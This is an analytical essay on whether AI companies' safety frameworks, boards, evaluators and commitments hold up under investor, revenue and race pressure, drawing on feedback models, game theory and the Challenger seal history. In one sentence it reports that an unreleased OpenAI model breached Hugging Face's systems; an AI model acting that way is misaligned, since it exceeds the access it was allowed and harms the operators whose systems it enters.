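# Whether AI companies' safety arrangements hold when their incentives change

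## What AI developers' safety arrangements are and what would make them stable

Frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published documents describing how such models could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. Companies and governments have set up safety arrangements to limit risks of this kind. These arrangements are standing rules, bodies and practices meant to keep a developer's conduct within a safety standard. Most are only a few years old. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first written framework of this kind in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have since followed.

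These arrangements take staff time and money and delay products, and the burden is heavier in some years than in others. Sooner or later a developer will fall short of one of its own standards, which counts as a departure even if nobody calls it a breach. Something may then bring the developer back to the standard, or the first departure may make a second easier.

### Six kinds of arrangement

**Internal safety teams** test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and advise on whether to release them. Their members are employees, so management can overrule, reorganise or dissolve the teams. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a team even exists. The Financial Times reported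 that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A **frontier safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. The developer writes, applies and revises it, but the revision process differs between companies. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document for legal compliance, lets a wider range of people and groups propose changes, from the Safety Advisory Group to the general counsel. The legal department manages the process, and material updates go to a board committee "for oversight",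 a weaker term than approval.

**Boards and trusts** have authority over management. Directors can replace a chief executive, and some developers have added another body, separate from ordinary shareholders, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees power to call for outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Both powers come from its scaling policy, which the board can amend after consulting the trustees. Powers written into a company's charter are usually harder to remove, but anyone with enough votes can still remove them.

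**Outside evaluators** are organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety claims. They form their own judgements, but the developer mostly controls what they may see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named four that would work on the company's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Anthropic requires organisations that review its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company, and says their income should not depend entirely on repeat work from Anthropic and similar companies. A developer can change such terms unless a contract or law prevents it.

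**Industry agreements** are promises that competitors make together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes the usual argument for them, which is that safeguards may lag behind the models unless companies coordinate, because each has a reason to outpace the others. The best-known agreement is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and to reduce those risks where necessary, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Each company carries out its own promise and can abandon it.

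**Law** is the only kind of arrangement that a developer cannot rewrite. Legislatures make it, and regulators and courts apply it, though companies lobby all of them. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to safety frameworks, including rules on revising them, but much of the substance still comes from the companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six systems of AI governance and treated developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually operating for the most capable models.

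A developer can therefore change or leave four of the six arrangements more or less on its own: its teams, its framework, its evaluators' access and its industry promises. These four can still be useful, but whether they last depends heavily on whether the developer continues to want them.

### Existing, obeyed, and still useful

Whether a safety arrangement exists, whether people follow it, and whether following it makes anything safer are separate questions. Discussion of AI companies often confuses them.

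Whether a safety arrangement exists is the easiest thing to check about it, but also the least informative. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative study whose cases include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, found that responsible-AI structures stayed visible at the companies while their influence weakened under pressure to deploy. The study is qualitative and can't measure how much influence the structures lost, but it shows why an organisation chart is poor evidence of that influence. Some organisations hadn't even produced the document they promised. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had accepted the Seoul commitments but not yet published a framework.

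Outsiders have a harder time seeing whether a company follows its own policy. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy and reported several shortfalls, which are still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days after the permitted three-month interval. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, so they may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk. The public knows about them because the company reviewed its own compliance and published the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found little evidence that existing checks on developers covered compliance with their frameworks.

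Anthropic now promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, which it says will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This check is useful, but a company can run every required test on time and still learn little from the results. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold margin between the models it had tested and the point of danger. The company later conceded that its methods could not give confident predictions about such a margin. Perfect compliance with that rule would not have shown how large the margin really was. The three-day delay clearly departed from the policy, but it was quite possibly harmless.

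### When a company changes the rule

A company can change its safety rules without the arrangement having failed. Models change every few months and testing methods improve, so a framework that nobody revised would soon describe the wrong dangers. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists planned updating among the frameworks' shared features. OpenAI had two good reasons to revise its main framework when it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. It had determined that a coming model might have reached a critical threshold for cyberattack ability, and another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

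Anthropic's late tests are harder to judge. The company overran its three-month testing interval and then lengthened it to six months. It said the shorter interval had pushed its teams into frequent, rushed testing at the expense of better methods, which may well be right. But a gradual loosening of limits would look the same, and one instance isn't enough to tell which this was.

When Anthropic dropped an implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI saw three options for the company. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise on paper and use an escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to play down the added risk. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and add other measures. Williams and Freund preferred the last option because they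 thought being honest about the company's constraints was better than keeping a commitment it would not follow. They also granted that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse. The change gave up real protection only if Anthropic would have paused, which nobody can observe; otherwise it mostly gave up the appearance of protection.

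*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (about 75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The count gives trivial and vital commitments equal weight, and the coding relied on language models and one human author. Still, the result is reason to ask for evidence when someone says a company is "just updating the policy". It helps to ask whether the new rule serves the same purpose as the old one, and whether the company found fault with the old rule before or after keeping it went against its interests.

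### Feedback and stability

Feedback is a process in which the result of an action affects what happens next. A thermostat provides correcting feedback. When a room cools below the chosen temperature, the thermostat turns on the heating, which warms the room back up. Reinforcing feedback occurs when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the cycle repeats until the sound becomes a howl within a second or two.

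Inside companies, departures from safety arrangements sometimes prompt a correction and sometimes lead to more departures. Suppose a product team releases a model without a required test. A reviewer might notice, and the board might hold the next release until the team has run the test. But if nothing bad happens, a second team might ask for the same exemption.

A safety arrangement is stable if correcting feedback outweighs reinforcing feedback over the range of pressures it is likely to meet. There may be departures from it, even frequent ones, as long as they shrink. Rost uses the term "institutional resilience" for a slightly different property, the capacity to degrade gracefully under stress through redundancy and the absence of any single point of failure. A company with several overlapping review bodies could still see its conduct gradually worsen if all of them tolerate the same decline.

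A small equation makes the definition precise:

x(t+1) = (1 + a − c) x(t)

Here x(t) is the size of the departure in period t, a is the rate at which it causes further departure, and c is the rate of correction. For example, x could be the number of overdue safety tests, starting at 10. With a = 0.3, staff let three more tests slip each period for every ten overdue, because they see that lateness has no consequences. With c = 0.4, reviewers clear four of every ten, so the backlog falls by a tenth each period. If they clear only two of every ten (c = 0.2), it grows by a tenth each period.

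| Periods elapsed | Backlog with c = 0.4 | Backlog with c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 25.9 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 67.3 |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured a or c for an AI company. The equation shows only that the outcome depends on which rate is larger, and that even a modest difference, if it persists, determines whether the problem fades or takes over.

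It is too simple in one respect, since it predicts the same outcome for large and small departures. Real reviewers have limited time. Suppose they still clear 40% of the backlog but can never manage more than four tests in a period. A backlog of 13 then leads to 3.9 new late tests and loses 4, so it slowly shrinks. A backlog of 14 adds 4.2, loses 4 and grows from then on. The tipping point, the level beyond which reinforcing feedback takes over, is between 13 and 14. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, found the same pattern in a computer simulation of NASA's space shuttle programme. As the simulated agency handed more work to contractors, risk barely changed until NASA could no longer oversee and integrate their work, and then it rose steeply. This finding is about a model, which the team built from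 interviews, accident reports and one member's long association with NASA.

Most slides away from a standard start well below any such point. Drift is gradual movement away from a standard through many small steps, each of which seems reasonable at the time. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) names four conditions that allow drift, and they fit the two rates fairly well. False assurance from past success raises a, because each departure that passes without harm makes the next look safe. Structural secrecy, in which specialised departments never see one another's information, lowers c, as does the erosion of independent oversight. Production pressure probably affects both, by rewarding shortcuts and hurrying the people who would catch them. Correction can also weaken later correction. Dulac and colleagues describe how fixing problems in the shuttle programme bred complacency,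 which led to cuts in safety work. Because accidents usually took years to arrive, the cuts seemed harmless. They concluded that a programme needs its closest safety examination when it looks most successful.

Safety culture also affects the rate of correction. Safety culture is the shared values and habits that govern how seriously people in an organisation take hazards and what they do when they notice one. Nuclear safety experts introduced the term in 1986 in their review of the Chernobyl accident. A company can open an anonymous reporting channel in a day, but whether an engineer uses it a week before a launch depends on what she expects her colleagues and managers to think of her. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, warns against assuming that culture produces safety by itself. Culture can make it legitimate for a junior pilot to override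 a senior one, though whether speaking up changes anything still depends on who has authority and what the organisation rewards.

Evidence on safety culture at AI developers is limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks, and eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture, a closely related idea. The grades cover only the written frameworks, so a developer with good habits but a brief document would score poorly.

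Neither rate stays fixed when incentives change. A rival's release can raise the reward for skipping a test, and a budget cut can remove the people who would have noticed. In the earlier example, the backlog starts at 10. If reviewers clear 40% of it each period, it falls to 5.9 after five periods. If they then lose half their staff and clear only 20% each period, it climbs back to 9.5 over the next five. Someone who studied only the first five periods would have called the arrangement stable.

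## When it pays to keep a safety rule and when it stops paying

A company that keeps a safety rule gives up something, perhaps an earlier release or a government contract, and gains something, such as customers' trust or an easier time with regulators. Game theorists call a rule self-enforcing when each party is better off keeping it, given what the others do. A rule can stop being self-enforcing even if everyone at the company cares about safety as much as before, because what the company gains and loses by keeping it also depends on investors, suppliers, customers and rivals. For AI developers, all of these have changed since 2023.

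### How developers' incentives moved

Anthropic's finances show the change most clearly because the company opened its accounts to prospective shareholders in October 2026. In September 2023, the month Anthropic published its first scaling policy, Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in the company. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Its revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

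Anthropic has also committed $630 billion to its computing suppliers across seven contracts, by Tully's count, and must pay 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts cloud purchases alone at $475 billion or more, and the total at up to $750 billion with chip leases. The totals differ because they count different things. Customers have made no matching commitment, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." During a long safety pause, the company would keep paying for computing power while less money came in. Some of its suppliers might gain from the delay, since Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI develop competing models.

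Anthropic isn't short of cash, though. Tully reports $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and about $3.45 billion of free cash flow in the first half of 2026. It could probably afford a delay of some months, but several years of slow growth would be much harder to bear.

Falling behind rivals can slow a company's revenue growth within a quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026) treats this as a disappointment in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz blames a run of Anthropic models that users disliked while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, though seasonal demand may explain part of the slowdown. Mowshowitz also interprets Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to automate AI research, and that it won't slow down alone.

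AI developers now compete for defence work. OpenAI's usage policy barred military uses until January 2024. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal with the department to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use.

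On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was worth $1.5 trillion at its debut, according to Combs's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). Outside shareholders have little voting power under Anthropic's share structure. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share price can still influence decisions, because it determines what employees' shares are worth and how cheaply the company can raise more money.

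Some other developers are in a different position from Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta can draw on advertising profits. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives 2027 as the expected year.

### The condition for keeping a rule

Suppose a company could skip a required safety test and release a model early. Let G be the one-off gain from doing so, and p the chance that someone finds out. If caught, the company loses L in every later period, because customers leave or regulators watch it more closely. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight the company gives to the next period compared with this one. With d = 0.9, a loss of 10 in the next period counts as 9 today, and the same loss one period later counts as 8.1.

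Over all later periods the loss adds up to

L(d + d² + d³ + …) = Ld/(1 − d)

The company suffers this loss only with probability p, so keeping the rule pays as long as

G ≤ pLd/(1 − d)

With p = 0.5, L = 10 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 45, so a gain of 30 doesn't tempt the company to break the rule. The table shows how that limit changes when the race alters d or L.

| Situation | p | L | d | Limit on G |
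|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 45 |
| The race makes the future count for less | 0.5 | 10 | 0.7 | 11.7 |
| Rivals' own departures soften the penalty | 0.5 | 4 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Both | 0.5 | 4 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

A gain of 30 exceeds the limit in every row except the top one. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the limit depends on d. A fall in d from 0.9 to 0.85 would lower the limit to about 28, which is less than the gain of 30.

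A race can lower d because the weight reflects both the company's impatience and the chance that it will still be around to suffer the penalty. A developer that expects one company to pull permanently ahead within two years has little reason to worry about its reputation in year five. A known end date weakens the incentive to keep the rule even further. Nobody can punish a company for breaking the rule in the final period, so the threat of punishment fails there, then in the period before, and so on back to the present. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, point out that far fewer kinds of behaviour are self-enforcing when everyone knows when the relationship will end.

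Changes since 2023 affect the condition in both directions, and nobody has measured the net effect. G has almost certainly grown. A delay that cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost about $1.7 billion, more than the company earned in the whole first half of 2025. L has grown too, since a scandal that took 1% off the value of a $1.5 trillion company would cost its shareholders $15 billion. Long contracts with suppliers give Anthropic a reason to care about the 2030s, which should raise d, but a belief that automated research will soon decide the race should lower it.

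The condition also leaves out any value that a company's leaders place on safety for its own sake. If they would give up an amount V to avoid endangering people, whether or not anyone found out, the limit rises to V + pLd/(1 − d). Sincere leaders can therefore keep the rule for longer than the table suggests. But V would have to grow with G to keep making the same difference, and a new chief executive may value safety differently.

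An outsider cannot tell from a company's compliance how far its gain from breaking the rule is below the limit. A company that would gain 30 keeps the rule whether its limit is 45 or 31. In both cases it runs the tests and publishes the reports, and its staff may sincerely believe that the rule is secure. Ten years of compliance would show only that the gain never exceeded the limit in those years. To learn the margin, an outsider has to ask what a delay would cost the company, who would discover a breach, and what customers would do about it.

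### Institutions that strengthen or weaken themselves

The pressure described so far has come from outside the arrangement. Greif and Laitin asked how an institution can bring about its own end. This is a puzzle for game theory because if everyone does best by keeping a rule, nobody has a reason to start breaking it.

Their answer concerns what they call quasi-parameters, which are conditions, such as wealth or loyalty, that people take as fixed when they decide what to do today but that the institution slowly changes. An institution is self-reinforcing if it changes these conditions so that people would keep its rules in a wider range of situations, and self-undermining if it narrows that range.

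In medieval Genoa, one of their cases, elected consuls drawn from the leading clans ran the city from 1096. The two main clans kept the peace because each was strong enough to deter the other from seizing control. Peace allowed them to trade together, which made the city richer and control of it more valuable. Each clan bought and fortified land, built up networks of supporters and taught its members to avenge the clan's honour.

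After 1154 the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, tried to regain control of northern Italy, and the danger held Genoa's clans together. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew his attention away, and the outside danger to Genoa fell to about what it had been before 1154, when the city was at peace. But Genoa was now much richer, and mutual deterrence no longer worked, so the clans fought a long civil war.

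In 1194 Genoa's clans agreed to bring in an outsider, the podestà, who governed for a year with his own soldiers. He threatened to side against any clan that tried to take over. The clans could believe him because he collected his pay at the end of his term, and a victorious clan would have had no reason to pay it. The system kept the peace for a while but gave the clans no reason to disarm. They went on fortifying their houses and recruiting supporters until the podestà could no longer maintain the balance of power between them. Venice's rules instead divided offices and profits among the clans regardless of their strength, and the city filled many posts partly by lot. A clan there gained little from building a private army, and the clans slowly lost importance.

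People keep following a weakening rule as long as it is still worth following, so their behaviour doesn't visibly change until the erosion passes a critical level. Habit can delay the change further. Greif and Laitin note that people can't observe every relevant condition, don't reconsider each rule every day, and hesitate to act differently while they expect others to carry on as before. When behaviour does change, often in a crisis, the change looks sudden, although its causes have built up for years.

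The same thing can happen in the earlier example. Suppose that keeping its safety rules wins a company customers, and that the extra business makes a fast release more valuable, so that G grows by 10% a year from 30 while the limit stays at 45. After four years G is 43.9 and the company has kept every rule. After five years G is 48.3 and keeping the rules is no longer in its interest. The company also becomes more fragile over time. A shock that cut the limit to 35 would not end compliance at the start, but it would two years later, when G is 36.3. Genoa's clans were similarly fragile when outside danger returned to its old level.

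AI developers could end up like Genoa or like Venice. A reputation for caution may bring in revenue that makes the next delay more expensive, as trade did in Genoa. It may also attract employees who would resign or speak out if the company broke its rules, which would raise both p and L. Greif and Laitin's theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger, and they already knew the outcomes when they applied it to Genoa and Venice. They also left open why the two cities adopted such different institutions. Their work is more useful for deciding what to watch than for predicting when a company will abandon a safety rule.

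### How one company's departure makes the next one cheaper

The penalty for breaking a rule depends partly on how many others have broken it. If a single developer skips a safety test, its customers and staff can move to a more careful competitor. Once four have skipped it, customers and staff have few alternatives, and a regulator that wants to punish a fifth must explain why it didn't punish the first four.

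The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this kind of spread in 1978, with a riot as one of his examples. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person does. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot, although the two crowds are almost identical.

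The condition for keeping a rule produces thresholds of this kind. For five companies with p = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the limit is 4.5 times L. In this example, L starts at 10 and falls by 2 each time a company breaks the rule.

| Company | Gain from breaking the rule | Limit when its turn comes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 |
| B | 40 | 36 |
| C | 30 | 27 |
| D | 20 | 18 |
| E | 10 | 9 |

All five companies break the rule, one after another, though Company E would have been nowhere near breaking it if the others had kept it. If B's gain were 35 instead of 40, A would still break the rule, but B would no longer have reason to do the same, and C, D and E would keep it too. That change lowers the average gain across the industry only from 30 to 29.

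Real developers do appear to watch each other. Williams and Freund thought other companies might use Anthropic's weakened pause commitment as an excuse, and that commitment also depends on rivals. In the wording Axios quotes, the promise to delay lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has "a significant lead". This clause isn't evidence of a cascade. A second company might loosen its rules under the same pressures without copying the first, and outsiders could easily mistake that for imitation.

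Granovetter's model also leaves out customers' reactions, which could stop the spread. When one company cuts corners, a competitor can advertise that it hasn't. If enough customers care, caution becomes more profitable for all the other companies.

### Race models and an experiment

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a one-off race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

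If two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ with safety level s, the other team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. To keep the other team from overtaking, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

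Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and greater enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, which complicates the case for having developers publish test results. But the race in their model happens only once, so nobody can punish the winner afterwards. This makes d zero in the earlier condition, and only the teams' own fear of disaster keeps them from taking more risks.

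*To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) models a race with many rounds, in which teams gradually copy whichever strategies have done best. Ignoring safety makes a team faster but exposes it to setbacks. When dominance can be achieved soon, teams that ignore safety tend to win. Whether that calls for regulation depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is very high, teams choose safety out of self-interest, and if it is very low, society benefits from the extra speed. Between these extremes, the teams' interests conflict with society's. In longer races, teams are under some conditions more cautious than is best for society.

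Both works concern imaginary teams that consistently pursue their interests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave by pairing participants recruited online and asking each to play a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Players earned 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and a tie split the prize. A winner could still suffer a setback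 and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 90% group who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. People facing a 90% maximum risk chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and a separate measure of their taste for risk didn't predict their choices. The findings that support the paper's title came from later, exploratory analysis. The strongest was that players tended to copy their opponents. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had roughly 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later on.

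The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates instead suggest slightly more Unsafe play when ahead.

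The experiment's results fit the threshold account better than they fit the paper's title. A rival's unsafe choice was the best predictor of the next unsafe choice, as one would expect if unsafe choices spread. But every participant was in a race, so there was no comparison group without competition, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the associations as causal. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas much of the harm from a bad decision by a developer's board could fall on strangers. A board also has lawyers, a safety team and months to decide.

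### When safety pays for itself

Safety has commercial value for much of what an AI developer sells, though models of an AI race can make it look like a pure cost. Businesses use Anthropic's models for coding and accounting, where a model that ignores instructions or invents figures is a bad product. Kahn reports that usage fees from business customers made up about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. Those customers can leave within weeks if a model is unreliable. This makes Anthropic's income uncertain, but it also means that research that makes a model more predictable can pay for itself.

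Keeping a safety rule can also earn a company money by improving its reputation. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But downloads don't necessarily bring in much revenue, and individual subscriptions are a small part of Anthropic's business. The public was also reacting to a dispute about weapons and surveillance. Finishing biological-weapons tests on time seems much less likely to attract a surge of new users.

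Legal liability also gives companies a reason to be careful, because they may have to pay for harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that markets and liability together work fairly well for product accidents and small risks. They give companies much less reason to prevent catastrophes that hurt people who aren't their customers. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company with $200 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the most the company can expect to pay is $200 million, so it has a financial reason to take only a tenth as much care as the danger warrants. Anthropic itself warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026), and no company could pay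 for harm on that scale.

Reputation also gives developers too little incentive to prevent serious AI accidents. Trout compares such an accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which damaged the standing of the whole industry. A developer that prevents one pays the full cost of its precautions but shares the benefit with its rivals. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, with an insurer that would monitor developers and set conditions for cover. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so has a commercial interest in that proposal, but the argument about limited assets is standard in the economics of law.

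A safety rule pays best when a customer suffers the harm, notices it soon and can tell who caused it. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the attack might harm none of the developer's customers, and investigators might never trace it back to the model. Frontier safety frameworks exist largely for dangers like this, where customers and courts give a developer the least reason to keep its rules.

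## How small departures from safety standards become normal

Investigators of many industrial accidents have found that people moved away from a safety standard a little at a time and believed throughout that they were working safely. They were often under ordinary cost and schedule pressure, but nobody had to decide to abandon the standard. By contrast, a company that weighs the gain from breaking a safety rule against the likely penalty knows that it is breaking one.

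### Rasmussen's three boundaries

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) draws on several decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to explain how small departures from safety standards become normal. It describes everyday work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe performance.

Written instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people keep trying slightly different ways of doing it. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Two pressures, which he called gradients, push work towards the safety boundary. Managers push for lower costs, which moves work away from economic failure, and staff look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while somebody keeps them up.

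People can usually tell when they are overspending or overworked, but they have much more trouble telling how close they are to an accident. This is partly because a well-designed plant has several overlapping defences, so when one lapses, nothing visible happens. Suppose a dangerous condition arises in a plant ten times a year, and three independent checks each catch it nine times out of ten. All three will miss it about once a century. If staff stop doing one of the checks, the other two will miss it about once a decade. The plant would still have about a 60% chance of running for five years without an accident, compared with 95% with all three checks, so the staff could easily conclude that they never needed the third.

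The same thing can happen in several departments at once. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew working patterns. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none could see how much of the ship's safety margin the others had already used. Rasmussen concluded that if one trigger for such an accident were removed, another would very likely set it off later, which is plausible but hard to test.

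He also doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people tend to adapt to them and use them up. He preferred to make the real boundary visible and let staff practise working near it. *Going Solid*, an article that applies his model to patient safety, describes how organisations set a marginal boundary some distance inside the true one. When staff recognise they have crossed it, they immediately try to get back. This correcting feedback depends on the marginal boundary not moving.

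Researchers later built a computer simulation of Rasmussen's model in which pressure for better performance could shift the boundary of what an organisation accepts. In a variety of scenarios, the simulated organisation drifted into operating at very high risk of catastrophic failure. Because the researchers had built those pressures into the simulation, the results show that Rasmussen's account is coherent, but not how often real organisations behave this way.

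### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which published its report that June, traced the history of the joint back more than ten years.

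Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments. Neither organisation expected hot gas to touch them. In a 1977 test, however, the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed, which could leave the second ring too loose to work as a backup. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In 1979 he drafted a memorandum repeating the objection more strongly, and the Commission found no reply to it.

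The first damage in flight came in November 1981. The table follows what inspectors found on four flights and how NASA and Thiokol responded.

| Flight | What inspectors found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Managers left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | NASA accepted that some erosion might happen again |
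| January 1985 | Hot gas had passed a primary ring and heated the ring behind it | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but... acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The engineers had technical reasons for continuing. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. But the original design standard allowed no erosion, and NASA and Thiokol worked out the new limits after the damage had begun.

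The April 1985 flight also exceeded the new limit, with almost twice the erosion that Thiokol had thought possible. Engineers explained that the 0.090-inch figure applied only to rings that sealed, and that this one never had. They blamed the leak check, in which technicians blew air into the joint before launch. The putty that shielded the rings could hide a faulty seal at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure of the check.

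The check also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. Nozzle joints had shown problems on 12% of flights when technicians tested them at 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. Witnesses from both organisations told the Commission that they had known higher pressure could cause more erosion, but had used it to be sure that each joint passed its test.

NASA's official records also stopped matching what its managers believed. In December 1982, Marshall formally stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup. Shuttle rules required a backup, so NASA approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Marshall's managers still assumed that the second ring would almost always work, and used this assumption to justify accepting damage to the first.

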